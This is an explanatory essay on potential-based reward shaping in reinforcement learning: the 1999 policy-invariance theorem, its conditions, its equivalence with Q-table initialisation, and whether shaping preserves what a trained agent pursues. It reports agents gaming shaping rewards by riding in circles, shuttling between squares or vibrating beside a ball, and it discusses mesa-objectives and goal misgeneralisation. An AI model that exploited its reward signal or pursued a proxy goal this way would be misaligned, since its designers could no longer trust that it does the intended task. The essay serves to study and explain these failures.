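# Whether reward shaping that preserves optimal policies also preserves what a trained agent values

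## Rewards, policies and what it means for a trained agent to have a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. After each action, the environment (whatever the agent acts on) returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play board games and control robots, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training large language models.

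Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training so that the agent learns faster. The danger is that the agent learns to collect these rewards and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one form of shaping, called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still presents this as the established safety guarantee for shaping rewards that stay fixed during learning.

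The theorem concerns the best behaviour in a mathematical problem, whereas training produces one particular agent and stops at one particular moment. Does shaping that preserves the best behaviour also preserve what that agent pursues?

### The decision problem

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to find its charging dock. The flat has three rooms in a row, bedroom, hall and kitchen, and the dock is in an alcove beyond the kitchen.

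Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, here the three rooms and the dock. The actions are what it can do, here drive towards the dock or away from it. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Suppose that the robot always gets where it steers, except that if it drives away from the dock in the bedroom, it hits a wall and stays in the bedroom. The reward is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. This is the task reward, R, which defines the job the designer wants done. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

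The discounted sum of rewards from some moment onwards is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives straight from the bedroom to the dock receives rewards of 0, 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.81. Taking longer would lower the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar row of squares to show the effect of setting γ to 0 or 1. At γ = 0, only the last move before the goal is worth anything. At γ = 1, a detour doesn't lower the return, so the agent can no longer use the values to decide which way to go.

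A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and only then follows the policy. Subtract one from the other and the result is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. For the robot the only optimal policy is to drive towards the dock from every room, and it gives these numbers:

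| Room | V | Q of driving towards | Q of driving away | Advantage of driving away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| Hall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

A new robot has none of this information, so many learning algorithms estimate V, Q or the advantage from experience. This learned estimate is called the critic. Actor-critic methods use it to help judge the actions of a separate policy, called the actor. Other methods have no separate policy, so the agent takes whichever action has the highest estimated Q.

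### Why designers add rewards

Until the robot first reaches the dock, every move earns 0, so the learning algorithm has no way to distinguish good moves from bad ones. Random wandering will soon bring the robot to the dock in a three-room flat, but may never do so in an office block. Researchers call such a reward sparse. One remedy is shaping, in which the designer adds a shaping reward F, trains the agent on R + F, and still judges its performance by R alone.

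Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 0.5 each time it drives from the hall into the kitchen, since that is progress. From the hall, going straight to the dock now has a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Shuttling between the hall and kitchen forever earns 0.5 on every second step, for a return of about 2.63, so the optimal policy is now never to dock. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

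Textbooks have long warned against rewarding an agent for reaching subgoals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the advice that "the reward signal is not the place" to teach an agent how to do its job, because the agent may find a way to reach the subgoals without achieving the real goal. The paper also acknowledges that rewards for intermediate steps can speed up learning, which is why designers keep using them.

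Potential-based shaping is meant to speed up learning without rewarding the robot for shuttling back and forth. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The robot gains reward when it moves to a more promising room and loses reward when it goes back.

### Three meanings of "invariance"

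Someone who says that a shaping method "changes nothing" may mean any of three things. Optimum-level invariance means that the shaped and unshaped problems have the same optimal policies. Training-level invariance means that the shaped and unshaped training runs pass through the same policies. Goal-level invariance means that the two runs produce agents with the same goals. The 1999 theorem establishes optimum-level invariance, which does not depend on any agent being trained.

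Shaping that preserves the optimal policies can still change the course of training. Potential-based shaping is designed to change how fast the agent learns. Bahrpeyma notes that invariance theorems of this kind fix the set of optimal policies but not the path a learner takes in finite time. An experiment in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how much that path can vary. They trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner, and set the potential of each square to its true optimal value, which ought to be the best hint a potential can give. Every optimal move then earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other move earns a negative one. They varied the number used to fill the agent's table of action values at the start. When it was zero, the agent soon found good routes, though its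 performance took longer to settle. When it was 1 or −1, the agent had still not converged after 100,000 steps.

If the table's entries start at 1, every untried action looks better than the ones the agent has tried, so it has to try them all. If they start at −1, an agent that happens to try a poor action early can keep repeating it, because it looks better than a good action the agent has not yet tried. The comparison is between shaped runs, so it does not measure how shaped runs differ from unshaped ones. But it shows that problems with identical optimal policies, and even identical shaping rewards, can produce very different agents when training is limited.

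Longer training would not remove the whole difficulty, because a task can have more than one optimal policy. If the hall has two doors into the kitchen, equally far from the dock, a robot that always takes the left door is optimal, and so is one that always takes the right. A shaping reward that makes the left side slightly more attractive in the first hour of training could give the robot a permanent habit of going left, which no measure of task reward would detect.

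A goal here means something a trained agent competently pursues, including in situations unlike its training, so a habit about doors is not yet a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it, and treats the way goals combine with knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, someone who aims to run the Boston marathon and also to avoid injury will still go on practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually. A list of what the runner did last week does not include that adjustment, and a record of what an agent does in the states it has met similarly does not determine what it will do when the dock moves.

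The reward used to train an agent does not settle what the agent's goal is. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which Murphy discusses, holds that what people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. That may be right as a thesis about how to specify a task, but a network trained on that specification may go on to pursue something else.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the base objective, the criterion training uses to select a system, from the mesa-objective, the criterion a trained system may itself use to select its outputs. Programmers write the base objective, while the mesa-objective, if the system has one, is whatever the training process found that performed well during training.

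In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may go to a door or, just as capably, to something red. An agent with either goal could have followed an optimal policy for every maze in the training set.

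Shaping might affect which goal an agent learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to pick up proxies for the intended objective that are easier to learn, for instance because they are rewarded more often. A shaping reward is designed to reward something more often. This is only a reason to suspect an effect, and the evidence has to come from trained agents.

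If two training runs pass through the same policies, and those policies match in every possible state, including states that neither agent ever visited, the finished agents will behave alike everywhere. If the policies match only on the states that came up in training, the red-door problem arises again. Two runs can also pass through quite different policies and still arrive at the same goal, so a difference in training does not prove a difference in goals.

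### Finding out what an agent pursues

Comparing the goals of two agents requires a way of ascribing a goal to each. The behavioural test is to change the situation and see what the agent pursues. For example, one can move the dock to the bedroom and watch whether the robot looks for the dock or drives to the alcove beyond the kitchen.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which they instructed to walk to a goal square on a grid. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another grid, two equally short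 paths led to the goal, one of them past a useless key, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Both paths were optimal, so a comparison with the optimal policy could not have revealed this preference. The researchers prompted the model and did not train it on the task, so the result is not evidence about shaping, but the same method could be used to study it.

Behaviour can mislead, however. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability, not the goal, and that a system with some other goal may behave as its designers wish while that is useful to it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a deeper objection with the example of a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the same run fits all three. If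 the maze contains no cheese, it may be impossible to tell whether the mouse is searching for cheese or wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

That conclusion may be right about absolute measurements, but testing goal-level invariance requires only a comparison, which is easier. If the shaped and unshaped robots face the same rearranged flat, both drive competently, and one goes to the dock while the other goes to the empty alcove, their goals differ under any reasonable description. Showing that two agents have the same goal is harder, because agents that behave alike in ten altered situations may behave differently in the eleventh.

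The structural test is to look inside the agent for the quantity that ranks its options. Depending on the design, this may be a critic, a learned model of the reward, or the criterion a planning program uses to choose among plans. The programmer can often read it directly in a planner, but finding it in a large network may take indirect methods. Arghal and colleagues, for example, trained small decoders, called probes, on the language model's internal activity and recovered a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's upcoming moves. An agent may also contain no such quantity. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which has been optimised to keep water in a bottle and does so very reliably, but does no optimising itself and contains no representation of that aim.

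The two tests can give different results for the same agent. Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent whose policy learned to move right, while its critic gave the highest estimates to positions near the wall at the end of the level.

They can also disagree about whether shaping made a difference. For example, the vacuum cleaner's shaping potential could equal the true value of each room, which is 0.81 for the bedroom, 0.90 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen, with 0 for the dock. Potential-based shaping lowers every optimal action value in a room by that room's potential, as Bahrpeyma sets out, so the order of the actions within the room stays the same and a perfectly trained robot drives to the dock exactly as before. But the bedroom, hall and kitchen now all have an optimal value of zero, so a perfect critic of the rooms no longer ranks the kitchen above the bedroom. Someone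 who infers the robot's goal from its behaviour in the flat will find the same goal with or without shaping, but someone who infers it from which room the critic rates highest will not.

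## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem that explains it

Machine learning borrowed the idea of shaping from animal training. An animal in a Skinner box gets food when it presses a lever. A trainer who does not want to wait for the first accidental press can feed the animal for approaching the lever, as Laud (2004) explains in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

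Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried this on a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The agent had to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. It learned with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates Q for the actions the agent actually takes and uses each error to correct its estimates for recent steps as well as the latest one.

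A beginner that keeps falling over will not find a goal a kilometre away, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, with no penalty for driving away from it. In these first experiments the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged that their reward function encouraged this. They eventually got the bicycle to the goal, but according to Laud they had to tune the shaping by hand to find a workable trade-off between balance and direction.

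*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a slightly changed version of the story, in which the bicycle rides small circles near the goal without ever reaching it. The original circles were large and nowhere near the goal, which makes sense because the reward was for direction, not closeness.

The same paper credits Ng, Harada and Russell with a version of the football example, in which the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. As with the bicycle, the agent can undo its progress without penalty and then earn the reward for that progress again.

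An obvious fix is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a bicycle robot, with a reward based on the cosine of the angle between the direction of travel and the direction of the goal. The cosine is 1 when the bicycle heads straight for the goal and −1 when it heads straight away, so at a steady speed the rewards and penalties around a circle cancel. But a bicycle that moved slowly towards the goal and quickly away from it would spend more time facing the goal than facing away, and would gain a little reward on every lap. The robot's other rewards probably make this a poor strategy, since the one for being close to the target has four times the weight. Still, it is hard to be sure that a hand-designed fix has closed every loophole.

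### A corridor with the same fault

The smallest example that shows the problem is the vacuum cleaner's flat with each room reduced to a square. Squares s0, s1 and s2 are the bedroom, hall and kitchen, and the goal G is the dock. The moves, the wall behind s0, the task reward and γ = 0.9 are as before, so walking straight from s0 to G is still worth 0.81. Entering G ends the episode (one complete run of the task).

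In the flat, only the move from the hall into the kitchen earned the extra 0.5. Now suppose every forward step earns it, including the last. Walking straight to the goal is then worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 ≈ 2.17

An agent that shuttles between s1 and s2 forever earns the bonus on every second step. From s1 onwards that is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), the same 2.63 as in the flat, so from s0 it is worth

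0.5 + 0.9 × 2.63 ≈ 2.87

The best policy is again never to arrive. More training would not help, because a perfect learner would shuttle too.

A smaller bonus would have been harmless. If the bonus is b, finishing from s2 is worth 1 + b, while going back and shuttling forever is worth about 4.74b. Shuttling is therefore worth more only when b is above roughly 0.27. But that threshold depends on the task reward, the discount factor and every loop in the environment. A designer who could work all of that out would have little need for a learning algorithm.

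### Why the potential removes the loop

Potential-based shaping, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), removes the incentive to ride in circles, however large the shaping rewards are. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens the potential to a topographic map. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, whichever path they took.

To see why this works, write x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through, in order. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

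[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(x₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(x₂) and the third takes that away. After N steps only the two ends are left:

γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀)

The first term goes to zero if the agent carries on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(x₀), whatever the agent does. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the proof in this form and compare it with conservative forces in physics, where the energy a journey takes depends only on where it starts and ends.

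It follows that shaping lowers the value of every action by the potential of the state the agent is in:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount is the same for all the actions in a state, so whichever action was best is still best.

The proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* derives this equation differently. It starts from the Bellman equation, in which the optimal value of an action equals its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The same identity holds for any policy, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return in the original problem also falls 0.05 short in the shaped one.

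In the corridor, let the potentials be 0, 1 and 2 for the three squares and 0 for the goal. The first two forward steps now earn 0.9 and 0.8. The step into G earns 1 from the task and −2 from the shaping, a total of −1. Walking straight to the goal is worth

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 1 = 0.81

which is what it was worth without shaping. The loop from s1 to s2 and back earns 0.8 on the way out and −1.1 on the way back. After discounting, that comes to 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19, so each lap now loses reward.

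The optimal action values, with and without the shaping, are:

| Square | Φ | Forward, unshaped | Back, unshaped | Forward, shaped | Back, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| s1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.729 | −0.10 | −0.271 |
| s2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −1.19 |

In every row, forward beats back by the same margin with or without shaping, but shaping reverses the order of the rows. Square s2 is the best square under the task reward and the worst under the shaped reward, because an agent there has already received its shaping rewards and is about to lose them. In the flat, by contrast, shaping with the true values only erased a perfect critic's ranking of the rooms.

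### What the theorem says about other bonuses

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that uses the theorem, also states its converse explicitly. If a shaping reward is not potential-based, then there exist some transitions and some task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original. Such a reward may still preserve the optimum in other environments.

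No set of potentials can produce a bonus of 0.1 per forward step in the corridor. Bumping into the wall at s0 earns no bonus, so Φ(s0) must be zero. Stepping back from s1 to s0 also earns no bonus, so Φ(s1) must be zero too, but then the forward step from s0 to s1 would earn no bonus either. Yet 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.27, so the best policy is still to walk to the goal. If the designer later cuts the task reward from 1 to 0.3, the same bonus makes shuttling the best policy, because at s2 finishing is worth 0.4 and going back is worth about 0.47.

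So potential-based shaping is the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. But most designers know something. Someone who builds a gridworld may not know where the walls will be, but knows that the agent can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues point out that the 1999 result does not cover such cases, because its proof may need an environment that the designer can already rule out. They prove that potential-based shaping is still the only safe form under many kinds of partial knowledge, provided that wherever a state might lead to two different next states, the agent might have a separate action leading to each.

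A designer who knows the exact environment can change the reward in more ways without changing the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all such changes for a given task, and potential-based shaping is only part of that set.

Bonuses outside the potential form can also do harm without creating a loop. Laud trained a simulated two-legged walker for 10,000 episodes, repeating each experiment ten times. Without shaping, it learned to walk about 12 metres. With a fixed shaping reward that favoured large steps, it learned faster and reached 12.5 metres, but it levelled off at 7 metres when the reward favoured medium steps and at about 3 when it favoured small ones. A plausible shaping reward with the wrong numbers can therefore be worse than none, though these runs don't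 show whether it changed the best policy or only hindered learning.

A designer can keep such a hint without losing the guarantee. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2015 method in which the agent learns how much of the bonus it can expect to collect from each state (the bonus's value function) and uses that function as the potential.

### The conditions

The terms in the sum cancel only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the agent. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves out γ, as an example of a form that loses the guarantee. In the corridor, this omission brings the loop back. Going from s1 to s2 now gives a reward of 1, and returning a step later gives −1, discounted to −0.9, so each lap yields a net 0.1. From s0, shuttling forever is worth about 1.47, more than the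 1.09 for finishing.

The other conditions concern how an episode ends. If it stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(x_N) does not vanish, and the agent's actions affect which state x_N is. Grześ gives an example where an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If γ is 0.9 and the starting state has a potential of zero, the agent earns 109 for the first and 900 for the second. It will choose the wrong final state whenever γ is above 10/99.

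The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last step then subtracts whatever the agent gained from its rising potential along the way, which is where the −2 in the corridor came from. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the last step to zero, but the agent then keeps what it gained by reaching the second-to-last state, and differences in potential between those states can mislead it in the same way.

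This also matters for time limits. Trainers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, so any state can be the last. Suppose the corridor has a limit of three steps, the potentials are as before, and the learner counts nothing after the cut-off. Walking straight to the goal is worth 0.81. An agent that wastes its first step against the wall and then walks to s2 ends on a potential of 2, which is worth 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.46. The best policy is now to stop one square short of the goal. If the designer treats the potential as zero at the cut-off, wherever the agent is, this agent's total falls to 0. In episodes that pass through s2 and continue, s2 can keep its usual potential.

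Grześ finds the same problem in a two-agent game where the agents' choices lead to a shared reward of 10, 9 or −10. Placing a large potential on the worst ending creates a new equilibrium in which both agents head for −10 and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also assumes that every policy reaches a final state with probability 1 and that the potential there is zero. The corridor would not qualify, because an agent can move back and forth in it forever.

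### The experiments of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell also tested whether potentials speed up learning. Their first task was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of -1, with no discounting. Because of the random moves, even an agent that keeps steering into a wall will eventually reach the goal, so the task satisfies the condition about endings.

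They used a rough estimate of the optimal value as the potential. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they divided the number of squares left to walk by 0.8 and made the result negative. In a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal in the far corner, so its potential is −22.5. The goal's potential is 0, as the theorem requires. They compared agents trained with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping.

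In the second task, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag collected, by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole journey. This rewards subgoals, which textbooks warn against, but in a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The experiment also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

They reported that such potentials can bring "substantial reductions in learning time". Laud objects that they demonstrated this without analysing it, leaving open which kinds of shaping speed learning up and which slow it down. He explains the difference by the "reward horizon", the delay between an action and an accurate judgement of its worth. If the potential equals the true optimal value of each state, the horizon is a single step, because the agent can tell at once whether a move was good. Most designers can only guess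 at that value, and the better the guess, the sooner the agent gets useful feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that for an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting the table from different values.

These experiments measured how quickly agents learned the task, not what the trained agents would do if someone moved the goal or the flags.

### What the bicycle is evidence of

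*Policy invariance under reward transformations* attributes well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. On that account, the heading reward changed the optimal policy, and the bicycle rode in circles because circling earned more reward. The corridor example shows how this can happen.

The case is a little less certain for the bicycle. Suppose every time step spent heading for the goal earns the same small reward. A straight ride earns it on every step until the bicycle arrives, while circling earns it on about half the steps but never ends. Leaving aside any reward for arriving, circling is the better policy only if a reward at the end of the straight ride is worth more than half as much as the same reward now. If the ride takes 10,000 time steps, the discount factor γ has to be above 0.9999. With a lower discount factor, the best policy would have been to ride straight,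 and the agent would have circled because it learned to do so early in training, earned reward for it and had not yet found a better policy.

On either explanation, the agent was still receiving the heading reward while it circled, so the case is not evidence about goals that outlast the reward. An agent that wanted to face the goal and one that had picked up a habit of turning would both have ridden in circles. Distinguishing them would require a behavioural test with the heading reward removed or the goal moved.

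Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to ride in circles. If the potential rises as the bicycle nears the goal, the agent loses as much shaping reward by riding away as it gains by riding back, apart from the effect of discounting. But if the goal lay to the north in every training run, the agent might have learned to ride to the goal or merely to ride north. The theorem does not determine which, as in the red-door problem.

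## A table-based learner for which shaping is a set of starting beliefs

The 1999 theorem describes the best policy but not how a learner moves towards it. A 2003 result describes that process exactly for learners that keep their estimates in a table.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm of this kind. The agent keeps one number, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes one entry:

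Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The first two terms in the bracket are a new estimate of what the action is worth, and subtracting the old entry gives the error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. The new estimate depends partly on the entries for s′, which start at whatever values the programmer chose.

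*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other receives none, but its programmer adds Φ(s) to every table entry for state s before training starts. If both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts throughout training.

The proof is by induction. Before the first step, neither table has changed. Suppose that the changes so far have been equal, so that each entry in the second table is still higher than in the first by the potential of its state. At the next step, the shaped learner's error includes the shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other learner gets no shaping reward, but its estimate for s′, which is multiplied by γ, is higher by Φ(s′), and the old entry it subtracts is higher by Φ(s). Together these differences also add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)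 to its error. The errors are equal, so the tables change by the same amount.

The two learners also act alike. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and adding the same number to the estimate of every action in a state does not change which action is highest. The same is true of an ε-greedy agent, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts greedily, and of a softmax agent, whose probabilities depend only on the gaps between estimates. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, including versions that also correct the estimates for recent steps, such as the one used for the bicycle.

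*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict because they require both learners to see the same sequence of samples. This requirement is milder than it sounds, since both learners choose each action with the same probabilities, so any sequence is as likely for one as for the other. The need for a table is a more serious restriction, because changing one estimate in a neural network also shifts others, and the equivalence is then no longer guaranteed.

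So a shaped learner trains like an unshaped one with different starting estimates. Their tables still differ after perfect training in the corridor, where s2 has the lowest value in the shaped learner's table and the highest in the unshaped learner's.

### One step and nine episodes in the corridor

The corridor's potentials are 0, 1 and 2 for the three squares and 0 for the goal. The learning rate is 0.5, and the shaped learner's table starts at zero. It steps from s1 to s2 and receives no task reward. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its estimate for "forward" at s1 rises from 0 to 0.4. The unshaped learner starts with 1 for both actions at s1 and 2 for both at s2. Its error on the same step is also 0.8, so its estimate rises from 1 to 1.4. Both learners' estimates at s1 are now 0.4 higher for forward than for back, although neither learner has received a task reward. With an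 all-zero table and no shaping, a learner's estimates would not have changed on this step.

The preference happens to be correct but is too strong, since the true margin at s1 is 0.171. The estimates at s2 are a bigger problem because they start at 2, while entering the goal is worth only 1. Suppose the agent is greedy, breaks ties by going forward, and starts every episode at s0. The numbers below are for the learner with the potentials in its table, but the shaped learner makes the same moves.

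In the first episode the agent walks straight to the goal, and its estimate for moving forward at s2 falls from 2 to 1.5. It has never tried going back from s2, so its estimate for going back is still 2. In the second episode it therefore turns back at s2 three times before it enters the goal on its ninth step.

| After episode | Steps in that episode | Forward at s1 | Back at s1 | Forward at s2 | Back at s2 | If learning stops here, the agent |
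|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.400 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 2.000 | shuttles between s1 and s2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.166 | 1.000 | 1.125 | 1.168 | shuttles between s1 and s2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.031 | 0.999 | shuttles between s0 and s1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 1.008 | 0.999 | reaches the goal |
| 8 | 3 | 0.921 | 0.929 | 1.004 | 0.999 | shuttles between s0 and s1 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.912 | 0.848 | 1.002 | 0.999 | reaches the goal |
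| True values | | 0.900 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 0.810 | reaches the goal |

If learning stops after any of the first five episodes, or after the eighth, the agent shuttles forever. Shuttling is not optimal here, and it is the behaviour that potential-based shaping is supposed to discourage. From the tenth episode on, the agent always walks straight to the goal. With an all-zero table and no shaping, it would have done so every time, but only because the tie-breaking rule happens to favour moves toward the goal.

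Some errors remain after the shuttling stops. The estimate for going back from s2 stays at 0.999, well above the true 0.81, because the agent no longer takes that action. Occasional random actions would eventually correct the estimate. If an action always leads to the same result, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the error in its starting estimate remains after n tries. After ten tries, about 0.1% of the error remains when α is 0.5, and about 35% when α is 0.1.

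Errors in a potential therefore last longest in states the agent seldom visits. But in a state the agent has never visited, the potential creates no preference between actions, because it raises the value of every action equally. It has the most influence in states the agent has visited only a few times, where it may account for everything the agent has learned.

### Why the same hint can help or mislead

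Wiewiora recommends using the potential as the table's starting values, and warns that a poor choice can slow learning badly. When starting estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates avoid this in deterministic environments.

Müller and Kudenko's experiment with a perfect potential showed how much the starting values matter, and they also explained why. Suppose every entry starts at the same value, Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, that action's estimated value rises only if the shaped reward is more than (1 − γ)Q₀. A useful potential makes the shaped reward higher than this threshold for steps towards the goal and lower for steps away from it. But a task reward of −1 per step can bring the shaped reward below the threshold for every step, and then the agent avoids whatever it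 has just tried, even if it was a step towards the goal.

The same reasoning limits how large a potential can be. If Q₀ is zero and the only task reward is 1 at the goal, the potentials must lie between 0 and 1. The corridor's potential of 2 is too large, because reaching the goal from s2 then earns 1 − 2 = −1, and after the first success the last step looks worse than turning back.

They fix the threshold problem by adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state. This adds b to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. If the ordinary task reward per step is r, the right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. The optimal policies and the ranking of the non-final states stay the same.

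The experiment used a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner, with a potential that grew as it approached. When only the goal gave a reward, the experiment combined starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with several shifts. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift gave erratic results. Some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. This happened because the potential has to be zero when an episode ends. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of zero, b is 1 and the shift is −20, so any step that ends an episode earns an extra 20, even if the agent has only run out of time. An agent that kept walking forever would also gain 20 after discounting, from an extra 1 per step, but its estimates don't reflect that early in training. Some agents got stuck returning to a square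 where an earlier episode had timed out.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the table with a neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. Their potential was higher the straighter the pole stood. With a shift parameter b of zero or below, agents learned faster and better than without shaping, but with a positive b their performance stayed close to zero. The way episodes end probably explains this too, since with γ = 0.99 and b = 1, dropping the pole brings an immediate extra reward of 100. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley and each step costs 1, the potential was the car's speed. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and they did best with b = 1, which is roughly the value the formula gives.

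### Advice about actions

A potential on states can mark the kitchen as promising, but it can't directly favor turning left. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the idea to potentials Φ(s, a) that also depend on the action. In one form, the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The terms cancel as before, but they leave −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action.

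Good advice can do harm if the agent doesn't add the potential to its table values when choosing an action. Suppose the advice at s2 is a potential of 0.5 for going forward and 0 for everything else. The true values are 1 for forward and 0.81 for back, so a perfectly learned shaped table contains 0.5 and 0.81. An agent that chooses from the table alone turns back. Adding the potential restores the values to 1 and 0.81, and the agent goes forward.

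The 2015 method for turning any bonus into a potential made a mistake of this kind. The agent learns the potential during training, and the method's inventors claimed that it needed no correction if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one. They trained agents on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The corrected method did, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

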